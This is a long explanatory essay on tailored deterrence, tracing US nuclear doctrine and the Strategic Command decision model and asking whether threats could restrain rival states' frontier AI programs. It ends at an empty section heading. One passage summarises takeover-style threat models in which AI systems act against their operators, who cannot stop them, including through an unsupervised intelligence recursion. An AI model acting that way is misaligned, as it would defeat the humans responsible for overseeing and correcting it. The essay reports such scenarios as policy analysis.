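# Tailored Deterrence and Its Application to Rival AI Programs

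## What deterrence means and what a rival AI program is

Tailored deterrence means fitting threats, promises and messages to what one adversary's leaders value, how they decide and the situation they face. The US Department of Defense named the practice in 2006, when officials were thinking about regional nuclear states and terrorist networks as well as great powers. Some strategists now propose deterrence for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because the first state to build a sufficiently powerful AI system might be able to dominate every other. The question is whether a threat fitted to one leader can stop that leader's state from seeking AI supremacy, a lead in AI large enough for one state to override the military and political resistance of others.

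Nuclear deterrence aims to stop an attack. A threat against an AI program would have to stop research and construction, much of it done by private companies, before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

### How a threat deters

Deterring someone means persuading them not to do something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. A speed camera deters a driver who would otherwise have sped. The driver could still speed but chooses not to, and this choice distinguishes deterrence from force. If police clamped the car, they would be using force, because the driver could not speed even if they still wanted to.

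Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm an adversary after it acts. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with devastating retaliation. This threat could not have stopped missiles in flight and could only make launching them ruinous. Deterrence by denial means persuading the adversary that it is unlikely to succeed. American and South Korean forces practise denial when they convince North Korean leaders that an invasion would fail to unify the peninsula under their rule.

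The journal article *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out a practical advantage of denial. Like the threat of retaliation, the power to deny influences an attacker's calculations beforehand, but it also helps to fend off an attack that does come, which retaliation cannot do. Once deterrence has failed, punishment restores nothing, and the adversary knows this.

Deterrence therefore depends on credibility, meaning the adversary's belief that whoever makes a threat is able and willing to carry it out. A parent who threatens to cancel a family holiday after paying for the flights is hard to believe, because the child can see that the parent would suffer too.

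Compellence is the use of threats to make an adversary stop or undo something already under way. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba, which was an attempt at deterrence. In October, with the missiles on the island, Kennedy demanded their removal, and that was compellence. It is usually the harder task, because the adversary has to give something up in public and cannot pretend never to have wanted it. The distinction matters for AI because the large programs are already running. A demand to halt one is compellence, while a warning against some step that its developers have not yet taken is deterrence. (US doctrine keeps a separate word, dissuasion, for persuading a state not to acquire a threatening capability at all.)

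These threats all work only through what the adversary perceives, so a bluff that the adversary believes deters as well as a real threat, and a weapon it doesn't know about has no deterrent effect. The adversary may also not look first at the cost. Echevarria (2025) proposes that planners study how an adversary weighs risk against benefit, as well as cost against benefit. The case for this is that autocratic governments can bear high costs and seem to care more about the probability that a venture will fail. If so, denial should deter them more than punishment. But a tailored threat has to fit a particular leader, who may be an exception to this generalization about autocracies.

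### What an AI program consists of

A frontier AI program is everything a country needs to build AI models that are among the best in the world. Developers train such a model by running an enormous calculation on many thousands of specialized chips, often for months, and they need more chips to run the finished model for users. The chips sit in data centers, and the largest of these draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers design the training and judge the results. Company executives decide what to build, and government officials subsidize the companies, regulate them or restrict what they can buy.

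An outside power can affect each of these parts in a different way. Chips can be counted and come from few factories, many of them in Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and data company founder Alexandr Wang compare the strategic importance of chips to that of uranium in the nuclear era. They expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Data centers are fixed and visible from space, so a rival can watch them and, at the extreme, attack them. Researchers can emigrate. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it, and it survives the loss of the building where it was developed. Much of the program's knowledge would therefore survive even if a rival carried out a threat against its buildings.

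The word "program" also suggests a single project under one director, like the Manhattan Project, but neither country has one. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms build competitive models. They include the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, a Tsinghua University spin-off, and the food-delivery company Meituan, which in June 2026 released a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure, because the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two companies made serious mistakes.

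Gul is writing about commercial competition, but the point also applies to threats. Harming one Chinese company would barely reduce the country's capability. A threat aimed at China's leader would work only if the leader could restrain many firms that compete fiercely with one another. The Chinese state can probably restrain its large companies, but it is much less clear whether it could be sure of restraining every smaller one and show a foreign government that it was sure.

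### Superintelligence, AI supremacy and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. No developer has announced such a system. The term describes what an AI system can do, whereas AI supremacy describes a state's position relative to its rivals, and either could exist without the other. Two rivals that built superintelligence in the same month might gain no advantage over each other. A state whose AI fell short of superintelligence might still get far enough ahead of its rivals to impose terms on them.

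Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection too, for example if AI could locate every missile submarine or intercept every warhead. AI supremacy is close to a strategic monopoly. Nobody has shown that AI can deliver either capability, and the paper presents them as possibilities. A government deciding how to treat a rival's program must still act on some estimate of how likely these capabilities are.

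Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to it. In one, companies and armies might hand over so many decisions that switching the systems off would be too disruptive. This fits the definition loosely, since for most of that process the systems would be doing what their operators asked. In another, one person might deliberately release a capable system without safeguards.

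The remaining route is through what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Suppose developers had one AI that could do world-class research at a hundred times human pace, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and safeguards built for one generation of systems would have to hold for successors that nobody had tested. The paper calls loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed, though this is a judgment and not a measured probability. A rival's program can therefore alarm other governments whether it succeeds or fails, because it might give the rival supremacy or produce a system that endangers everyone.

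### Where AI stands in December 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in that period, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

More recent estimates fall within the same range. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, covers a Mozilla report on Chinese models that anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) among the causes.

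The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, puts the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure and a lag of several months can both be right, because a few points near the top of a scale may take half a year to gain. Rankings also shift quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

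Four to nine months is a fair summary for publicly available models. These comparisons exclude the models that companies keep internal, which are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most want to know about.

The lag also depends partly on what American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and other channels. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the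 main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

AI does a growing share of AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The doubling is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses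 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast gains in the skills that AI research draws on, based on METR's tests of public models, and finds that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

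When AI progress is twice as fast, a seven-month lead represents what used to be fourteen months of progress. A follower can narrow that gap by using AI, including American models, in its own research. But if governments need months to agree on a threat, deliver it and wait for an answer, the program they meant to deter may have changed substantially by then.

### Washington's program as the one to deter

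Most discussion of tailored deterrence treats the United States as the country making the threats. In AI, it could as easily be the country that others want to restrain. If any country is near AI supremacy, it is the United States, whose companies have built every frontier model since 2023, so officials in Beijing have more reason than officials in Washington to look for a threat that works.

There are signs of that concern. ABC News reported that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI that singled out Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools for finding and weaponizing software flaws. Chen was writing about hacking, deepfakes and political security, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think about supremacy.

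After a US congressional commission suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues replied that China "would not sit idle" during such a project and would move to prevent it. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Their prediction about China is also an American inference about Chinese leaders, with no Chinese decision behind it so far, but it follows the ordinary logic of deterrence, which is the same for every government.

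A Chinese planner tailoring a threat to the United States would have to choose whether to aim it at the president, who can restrict the companies, or at the heads of three firms, who decide from month to month what to train. An American planner has a different problem, because the leader in Beijing sees American companies ahead and may hear a warning against seeking supremacy as an instruction to stay behind.

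## How US doctrine moved from one threat for all to a threat for each adversary

American officials tailored threats to particular leaders decades before the Defense Department named the practice in 2006. But for about ten years in the middle of the Cold War, declared US policy was based on the idea that one threat would deter any sane leader.

### Assured destruction

In the mid-1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara set a public standard for how much nuclear force the United States needed. US forces had to be able to respond to a Soviet attack by destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had about 235 million people, so even the lower figure meant killing nearly 50 million. McNamara called this capability "assured destruction". *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) describes it as the main declared US approach until the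 mid-1970s.

McNamara also used the standard to hold down spending. Nuclear weapons destroy cities and factories easily, so a fairly modest arsenal could meet the standard. It did not cover the whole US war plan, which also targeted Soviet nuclear forces, other military forces and political leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in U.S. National Security Policy*, a January 2010 report to Congress.

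One standard was enough only if all rational leaders would respond to the same threat in much the same way. Faris connects this assumption with the economist Thomas Schelling, who brought the "rational man" of economic theory into the study of deterrence, and says the political scientist Kenneth Waltz stated it most explicitly. The assumption is easier to defend than its critics suggest, since a Soviet leader did not have to share American values to want 50 million citizens to stay alive. But it is a poor guide to what a leader will risk when the stakes look smaller, and it can lead analysts into mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary reasons and values things as they do. In 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, explained that US analysts had misread the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis because they were so sure Soviet leaders would avoid a confrontation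 that they tended to dismiss the evidence of missiles.

The strategist Keith Payne has argued since the early 1980s that deterrence should start from the particular opponent. In *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, Payne (2026) treats "easy deterrence" as another name for minimum deterrence, the view that a small arsenal is enough. Payne associates this view with McNamara's standard and with present-day critics of tailoring who want smaller nuclear forces. Payne argues instead that deterrence is difficult because leaders differ in their goals and their tolerance of risk, and some may not respond to any threat. A group of psychiatrists took this position before Payne, concluding in 1964 that theories of universal rationality rest on "dubious psychological assumptions". The scholars Gordon Craig and Alexander George also took it, writing in 1995 that nothing can replace knowledge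 of how an adversary thinks.

Much of this history comes from advocates of tailoring. Payne co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published Faris's paper, and Faris credits him with introducing the approach after the Cold War.

### What Soviet leaders valued most

The idea of tailoring threats to each adversary is older than assured destruction. In 1951 Nathan Leites, of the research organization RAND, published a study of how Soviet leaders made decisions and why US policy should take account of it. The political scientist Alexander George returned to the subject in 1969, arguing that the beliefs of individual leaders deserved more study.

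Payne finds the same thinking in official policy from 1974, when Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued new guidance on using nuclear weapons. President Carter took it further in Presidential Directive 59, signed in 1980. Carter's officials had concluded that Soviet leaders valued their political control and military forces above all else, and that the United States would deter them best by threatening those. A threat to cities, by contrast, relies on leaders wanting to protect their population.

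Another reason for the change was credibility. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, carrying out a threat against Soviet society would probably have meant losing American society too. The Congressional Research Service recounts that by the early 1970s many people doubted Moscow would believe such a threat. A president might more plausibly order a limited strike on military targets. The case for the policy changes of the 1970s therefore rested on both what Soviet leaders cared about and what they would believe, and it is hard to tell how much each consideration contributed.

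Threatening control and military power also required far more weapons than threatening cities, because command bunkers and missile silos are small, hardened and numerous. The war plan came to cover thousands of sites, and the United States wanted to be able to destroy them even after losing many of its own weapons to a first strike. By the late 1980s, the United States had nearly 12,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

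### From one adversary to several

When the Soviet Union collapsed, US planners lost the adversary they had spent forty years studying. They had sized the arsenal to deter Moscow and assumed it would also deter anyone else. In 1992 General Lee Butler, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's long-range nuclear forces, said the war plan was becoming a set of varied options "tailored to a threat environment of greater nuance and complexity". Faris dates the doctrine's introduction to 1993, when Payne briefed a Strategic Command conference on deterring emerging nuclear states. Butler's remark suggests that the command was already using the word, at least.

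The Bush administration's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of what nuclear weapons are for and how many the country needs, broadened the means of deterrence. It grouped nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and cyberattacks, and added missile defenses and a weapons industry able to respond to new demands. Offensive forces would deter by punishment, making aggression more harmful to the attacker, and defenses would deter by denial, making it less likely to succeed.

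The administration also changed how it chose targets, starting from the capabilities a future adversary might have instead of from one named enemy. This is in tension with tailoring, which depends on knowing who the adversary is. The two are compatible if the Pentagon considers capabilities when deciding what to buy and the adversary's identity when deciding how to use it.

In its 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, a broad statement of military strategy, the Defense Department called for a shift from "one size fits all" deterrence to "tailored deterrence for rogue powers ...". Rogue powers meant hostile regional states such as North Korea and Iran. The best-known terrorist network was al-Qaeda, and the near-peer competitors were Russia and China.

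The department gave little explanation of how this would work. It did not say what officials needed to know about each adversary or how they could send a message to one state without others receiving it. Strategic Command partly addressed this later that year with a Joint Operating Concept that modeled an adversary's decision. Even so, the Congressional Research Service found in 2010 that there had been little discussion of tailored deterrence in Congress or among the public.

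US strategists were generally more confident that they could deter major powers than the other two classes of adversary. Major powers seemed more cautious and had less reason to fear that Washington would overthrow them. A rival AI program would most likely belong to a major power. But a leader who thinks AI supremacy would let the United States impose its will has one less reason to be cautious.

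### Three senses of tailoring

After 2006, specialists used "tailoring" in three senses. One is tailoring to actors and situations, which means working out what a particular leadership wants and fears, and specifying which of its possible acts to prevent. "Deterring North Korea" is too vague to plan for. If the United States warns that it will destroy the North Korean government should its army cross into the South, the warning may prevent an invasion. But if North Korea invades anyway, its leaders will already expect to lose everything, and the United States will have little left to threaten them with if they consider using a nuclear weapon.

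Tailoring capabilities means choosing the tools that suit the case, which may include nuclear weapons, conventional missiles, defenses, troops stationed nearby or economic sanctions. Some officials and analysts thought this called for new nuclear warheads, such as low-yield ones (with a smaller explosive force) or ones that burrow underground before exploding. Others thought it called for better alternatives to nuclear weapons. The Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some submarine-launched missiles, but many in Congress worried that Russia or China might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

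Tailoring communications means sending a message that the adversary will understand and believe. This is hard because other governments are listening too. Even if US officials described missile defenses in Europe as a response to Iran, Russian leaders could conclude that the defenses were aimed at them. A threat can also become less credible later. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, and many readers took this as a nuclear threat. Saddam did not use them, though nobody can be certain why. Bush and several senior officials later wrote in their memoirs that they would never have responded with nuclear weapons, which gives other leaders less reason to believe a similar warning.

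Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official under George W. Bush, gave a definition that covers all three senses. He said the United States had to know which assets an adversary valued, identify the military tools that could threaten them, and tell the adversary that the United States could destroy those assets. This is a narrow version of tailoring because Henry mentioned only military threats and left out anything the adversary might gain by holding back.

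### Later reviews and the strategy for North Korea

The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review reduced the number of states that the US could threaten with nuclear weapons. The administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none and were meeting their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they attacked with chemical or biological weapons. The promise did not cover North Korea or Iran. Faris's list of official documents that endorse tailoring includes the 2018 and 2022 reviews but not the 2010 review.

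In 2018 the first Trump administration revived the language of 2006, rejecting "one size fits all" deterrence and promising a tailored approach. It also wanted more kinds of weapons. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the 2018 review's call for "expanding flexible U.S. nuclear options now, to include low-yield options".

The Biden administration's 2022 review kept separate approaches for separate adversaries. It warned North Korea that Kim Jong Un's government could not use a nuclear weapon and survive. Like Presidential Directive 59, this threatened the leaders' hold on power. The two administrations disagreed about what nuclear weapons were for, and Biden's officials wanted to move toward declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. Both administrations kept tailoring, which supports Payne's description of tailoring as bipartisan.

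In October 2013 the American and South Korean defense chiefs signed a formal Tailored Deterrence Strategy for North Korea's nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. It centered on peacetime and wartime scenarios in which North Korea might use such weapons or threaten to. The two countries' defense chiefs signed a revised version in November 2023, after North Korea had tested missiles able to reach the continental United States. The strategy has to convince Kim Jong Un that an attack would be ruinous, and convince South Koreans that they can rely on the United States and do not need their own nuclear arsenal.

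### The documents of 2026

The second Trump administration has replaced the posture review with less public work on nuclear strategy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the Pentagon did not plan a formal review and that the first Trump administration's policy on when to use nuclear weapons was "very good". Two days later he told a House committee that officials were thinking about "a nuclear strategy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). *Trump’s nuclear review* (2026), a commentary by Creedon, Edelman, Payne and colleagues, calls the work a "close hold mini review".

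The Pentagon had not published the strategy by early December. In August, Colby told a Strategic Command symposium in Omaha that the Pentagon would not release the review to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress before new guidance on nuclear use takes effect, but the Arms Control Association (2026), a group that favors reducing nuclear arsenals, thinks any public description may stay muted.

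Outsiders can therefore judge the strategy only by what officials have said about it. Colby wants more limited nuclear options for regional wars, where US interests are real but the country's survival is not at stake. The reasoning is that an adversary may doubt a threat of enormous destruction over a limited interest. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes Colby as adding that a president presented with such an option might refuse to use it.

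This approach tailors deterrence to a situation and to what an American president would plausibly do, and hardly at all to what a particular Chinese or Russian leader values. Colby came closer to the doctrine in 2022, while out of government, when he recommended limited nuclear strikes on "interests and targets that the Chinese government values" that would stop short of provoking massive retaliation. In Omaha, he also gave adversaries a reason to doubt threats that rest on the existing weapons, because he said, as an official, that a president might refuse to use them.

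The Navy's new deterrence concept has a wider scope. *Surface Navy 2026* (Fabey, 2026) reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the service's top officer, said in January 2026 that deterrence made up nearly 90 percent of what the Navy does. Caudle promised a concept that would constrain adversaries' behavior, prevent miscalculation and help the Navy assess whether its operations deter anyone. His message to the fleet that month, the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4*, uses "tailored" to describe groups of ships and equipment assembled for a task, so the term refers to capabilities. Caudle introduced the finished concept on December 3. It is meant to identify how the Navy can affect adversaries' choices, according to *Caudle introduces new deterrence initiative aimed at influencing adversaries* (Ceder, 2026). Every form of deterrence aims to do that, so this goal does not show that the Navy intends to study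 one leader at a time.

### Whether the change was in whom or in how

In a 2010 report, the Congressional Research Service doubted that tailored deterrence was new, judging that it changed whom the United States would deter more than how. Throughout the Cold War, officials had adjusted targets, plans and forces to make their threats credible to Soviet leaders. The Bush administration did the same for more countries, and said more explicitly that it might use nuclear weapons against states with chemical or biological weapons but no nuclear ones.

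This seems right about nuclear targeting, and advocates of tailoring largely agree. Payne traces the practice to 1974, so the 2006 review gave an old method a new name. But if the longer list of countries had been the main point, the doctrine should have faded when the Obama administration shortened the list in 2010. It survived, and later administrations applied it mostly to the same few states. The report was also about nuclear weapons, so it had less reason to consider sanctions, defenses or diplomacy, where we would expect most of the change in how the United States deters.

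In a working deterrent relationship, each side knows what will happen if it acts and can believe that it will be left alone if it does not. The Congressional Research Service report also criticized the Bush administration for focusing more on being able to destroy whatever an adversary valued than on that relationship, but this criticism has received less attention. Henry's definition has the same gap. This gap matters more for AI than it did for nuclear attack, because a state that stops working on advanced AI may fall behind a rival that continues, and a threat alone does not protect it from that.

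### Whether tailoring is a case for more kinds of weapon

Some also suspect that tailoring exists to justify new nuclear weapons, and the history partly supports them. Presidential Directive 59 replaced a few easy targets with many difficult ones. In 2018 the Trump administration endorsed tailoring and asked for low-yield weapons in the same review, and the current administration is again looking for limited options.

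Payne argues that because opponents value different things, the United States needs forces that can threaten all of those things, including hardened and defended sites. Payne accepts that this requires a larger and more varied arsenal than minimum deterrence does, but says that critics who reject tailoring tend to care more about reducing the number of weapons than about deterring effectively. In Payne's view, these critics should have to explain why their alternative would deter better, and none of them has. Payne adds that studying an opponent closely can also reveal that no threat will work, in which case relying on deterrence could be a lethal mistake.

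This last point is the strongest part of the answer, because a doctrine that existed only to sell weapons would not need it. The demand that critics prove their case is weaker. Payne concedes that nobody knows whether tailoring has ever made the difference between success and failure, since successful deterrence leaves little evidence. He points out that deterrence has not failed catastrophically since the United States adopted tailoring, but it did not fail catastrophically in the decade of assured destruction either.

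Adding options also need not require more weapons. Pentagon official Kadlec told a congressional subcommittee that work on additional regional options would focus on "using the existing stockpile and existing platforms", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The association sees a possible benefit in Colby's approach, because putting less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces could weaken the case for expanding the long-range arsenal. But it objects that limited options offer cheaper deterrence at a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. That objection applies to a particular choice of weapon, so a planner could accept it and still think that a threat should fit the leader who receives it.

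## How the doctrine models an adversary's decision

To tailor a threat to a leader, planners need to understand how that leader will weigh it. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), a guide for commanders, sets out the Pentagon's model. It centers on the adversary's decision calculus, which is how the adversary weighs the benefits and costs of acting and the consequences of restraint. Deterrence succeeds when the adversary judges restraint to be the better choice.

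### Benefits, costs and the consequences of restraint

Suppose a ruler is thinking of invading a neighbor for its oil. The ruler judges how much the oil is worth and how likely the invasion is to capture and keep it. The ruler also judges how bad harms such as dead soldiers, sanctions or a bombed capital would be, and how likely each is. A valuable prize that looks out of reach may tempt the ruler less than a modest one that looks certain, and a terrible punishment may do little to deter a ruler who doesn't expect to suffer it.

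US Strategic Command holds that the ruler also considers what will happen if there is no war. Its term for this expectation is "the consequences of restraint." A ruler who expects a coup unless the invasion goes ahead may choose a war that would look worse than a quiet decade. Strategic Command therefore considers accounts of deterrence incomplete when they advise only making the costs of war exceed its benefits, as many do.

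The concept contains no equation, but a short one captures most of it. The adversary acts when

*pB − qC > R*

B is the benefit the adversary hopes to gain and p is the chance of gaining it. C is the cost it might pay and q is the chance of paying it. R is the value of restraint. All five are the adversary's own estimates and may be mistaken. If the adversary's present position is set at zero, R is negative whenever the adversary expects restraint to leave it worse off.

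This is a simplification. Leaders face many possible benefits and costs at once and can succeed in part. They may also escape the costs if they win quickly, so p and q can depend on each other. R stands for a set of outcomes, each with its own value and probability. In *Waging Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Chilton and Weaver (2009) list four variables because they count the benefits of restraint separately from its costs. General Kevin Chilton was then head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver had co-written the concept. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, Schaub (2009) describes the same choice as comparing the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying.

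### Three ways to change the result

The doctrine offers three ways to influence the decision, and each works mainly on one part of the formula.

Denying benefits, or deterrence by denial, lowers p or B. Missile defenses lower p. The ability to keep U.S. forces and the U.S. economy running after an attack on U.S. territory lowers B, because even a successful attack then achieves less. Imposing costs, or deterrence by punishment, raises q or C.

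The United States can encourage restraint, and so raise R, by adding a benefit to holding back or removing one of its drawbacks. US Strategic Command's example of an added benefit is India's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan can expect no Indian nuclear attack as long as it does not launch one, and India gives up little because its defense plans do not require striking first. In wartime, the United States might offer a leader exile in another country, or tell the officers in charge of chemical weapons that it will treat them well afterwards if they refuse to fire. It might also fight in a way that the enemy will not mistake for the start of a larger war. The adversary may dislike the result of restraint, as long as it finds that result acceptable.

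One measure can affect several terms. Good defenses lower p, and they also raise q, because a country with less to fear from a counterattack can threaten retaliation more believably. Some measures have opposing effects. A force able to destroy an adversary's missiles in a first strike makes both aggression and waiting more dangerous for the adversary, which may lose its missiles if it does not use them soon. If such a force raises qC by 10 and lowers R by 20, the adversary has more reason to attack. Strategic Command acknowledges this problem in a footnote and adds elsewhere that rapid preparations for war may lead an adversary to act sooner.

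To apply the model, planners first specify which adversary they want to deter, from what action, and under what conditions. They then estimate how the adversary's decision-makers see each term in the model, choose which terms to change, pick measures that might change them, and watch the response. They may need to reach several people, since the concept does not treat a state as a single decision-maker. A general who is ordered to fire weighs the decision separately from the president who gives the order.

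In the concept's example, an adversary might escalate a limited war. Planners could try to convince its leaders that the United States will overthrow them if they escalate and leave them in power if they do not. The threat works only if the leaders also believe the promise to leave them in power. Strategic Command concedes that deterrence may have little or no role when American aims rule out any outcome the adversary could accept.

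### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 shows why the consequences of restraint matter. The United States had cut off oil sales that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Many senior Japanese officers thought a war would probably end in defeat. But US Strategic Command explains that Japan's leaders considered a long war less bad than the loss of international standing that would follow if their industry ran out of raw materials.

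Some invented numbers show how this could lead to an attack. Suppose Japan's leaders saw a 0.2 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.8 chance of a cost of 100. The expected value of attacking would be 20 − 80, or −60. If they valued restraint at −70, attacking would still be the better choice, and deterrence would fail even though the expected cost of attacking was four times the expected benefit.

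With these numbers, a fairly small change to any part of the calculation would have reversed the decision.

| Change | Value of acting | Value of restraint | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −60 | −70 | Attack |
| Chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | −75 | −70 | Hold back |
| Chance of paying the cost rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | −75 | −70 | Hold back |
| Some oil sales resume, so restraint improves to −50 | −60 | −50 | Hold back |

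The embargo belongs on the restraint side of the formula. It hurt Japan whether or not Japan attacked, so it made restraint worse without adding to the harm Japan could expect from attacking. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China before trade resumed, so refraining from a new war would not have been enough to restore the oil supply. A sanction deters a future act only if the adversary expects that not committing the act will prevent or end the sanction.

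The formula also shows a limit to threats. Acting can never be worth less than −C (−100 in this example), its value when the adversary is certain to suffer the full cost and gain nothing. If Japan's leaders had valued restraint at −110, the United States could not have deterred them by making defeat more certain. It would have had to threaten a greater cost or offer a better alternative to war. The same would apply to a leader who thought that losing an AI race meant losing the country's independence.

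Nobody can recover the numbers that Japanese leaders had in mind, if they had any, and using a single set of values hides the disagreements among them. The example shows that the model can explain a war that looked unwinnable to many of the leaders who started it, but it doesn't establish whether they reasoned this way.

### Leaders who accept risk

The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10, but people don't. A cautious leader may find even a small chance of catastrophe unbearable, while a leader willing to take risks tends to discount possible costs in pursuit of large gains. US Strategic Command calls this trait risk-taking propensity and advises commanders to understand it before they plan anything else.

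A leader might believe that an attack is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 120, and that holding back changes nothing. The attack's expected value is 50 − 60, or −10, so the leader holds back. A risk-acceptant leader who agrees on these facts and has heard the same threat, but gives possible losses only half their weight, gets 50 − 30, or +20, and attacks.

Making a threat more severe has less effect on the second leader, because half the increase disappears. Strategic Command therefore emphasizes denial more when adversaries accept high risks or care about the outcome far more than the United States does.

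Risk propensity also changes the effect of uncertainty. During the Cold War, American officials came to believe that keeping an opponent guessing about the US response would strengthen deterrence. Chilton and Weaver think this probably held for Soviet leaders after the Cuban missile crisis, but suspect it was specific to them. Suppose a vague warning leaves the chance of severe retaliation anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A cautious leader will plan for 0.8, while a risk-acceptant one may assume 0.2, take the vagueness as a sign of weakness and see an opportunity. Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 while unsure how the United States would respond.

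The concept also borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. One of its main findings is that people will often gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for a gain of the same size. If this holds for heads of government, a leader who is cautious in good times may become reckless when the country's position is worsening. Lowering R would then weaken deterrence in two ways, by making restraint less attractive and by making the leader readier to take risks. Risk propensity would also depend partly on circumstances, which makes it even harder to judge a leader from outside.

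### What the model assumes

US Strategic Command's most important stated assumption is that the act to be deterred results from a deliberate decision, so its model excludes accidents and automatic responses. A threat cannot change what happens when an officer misreads a radar screen, and it may make a mistake more dangerous if it puts the other side's forces on alert.

The adversary must also choose by comparing the outcomes it expects from different courses of action. Outsiders must be able to identify and influence at least some of the values and perceptions behind that choice, and American officials must know that the adversary may be capable of an attack. Strategic Command also assumes that some adversaries will be extremely hard to deter because of how they see the world, but that truly irrational ones are extremely rare.

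"Irrational" here describes only someone who chooses at random or without considering the consequences. A leader who would sacrifice thousands of lives for a religious duty or a place in history is still rational if the leader chooses acts for what they are likely to achieve. This definition makes the assumption that adversaries are rational easier to accept, but a planner who knows only that an adversary is rational knows almost nothing about what the adversary wants.

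Schaub thinks the model improved the official understanding of deterrence, but that analysts using such models tend to look for costs and benefits from abroad, while a leader may care more about rivals at home. Governments sometimes start foreign conflicts to unite the country or save a failing ruler. The formula can include such motives, since a likely coup lowers R just as an oil embargo does, but analysts have to think of including them. Foreign governments also have few ways to protect a ruler from the ruler's own generals. Schaub adds that scholars have paid little attention to the benefits of restraint, so planners have the least guidance on the part the doctrine added.

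### Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991

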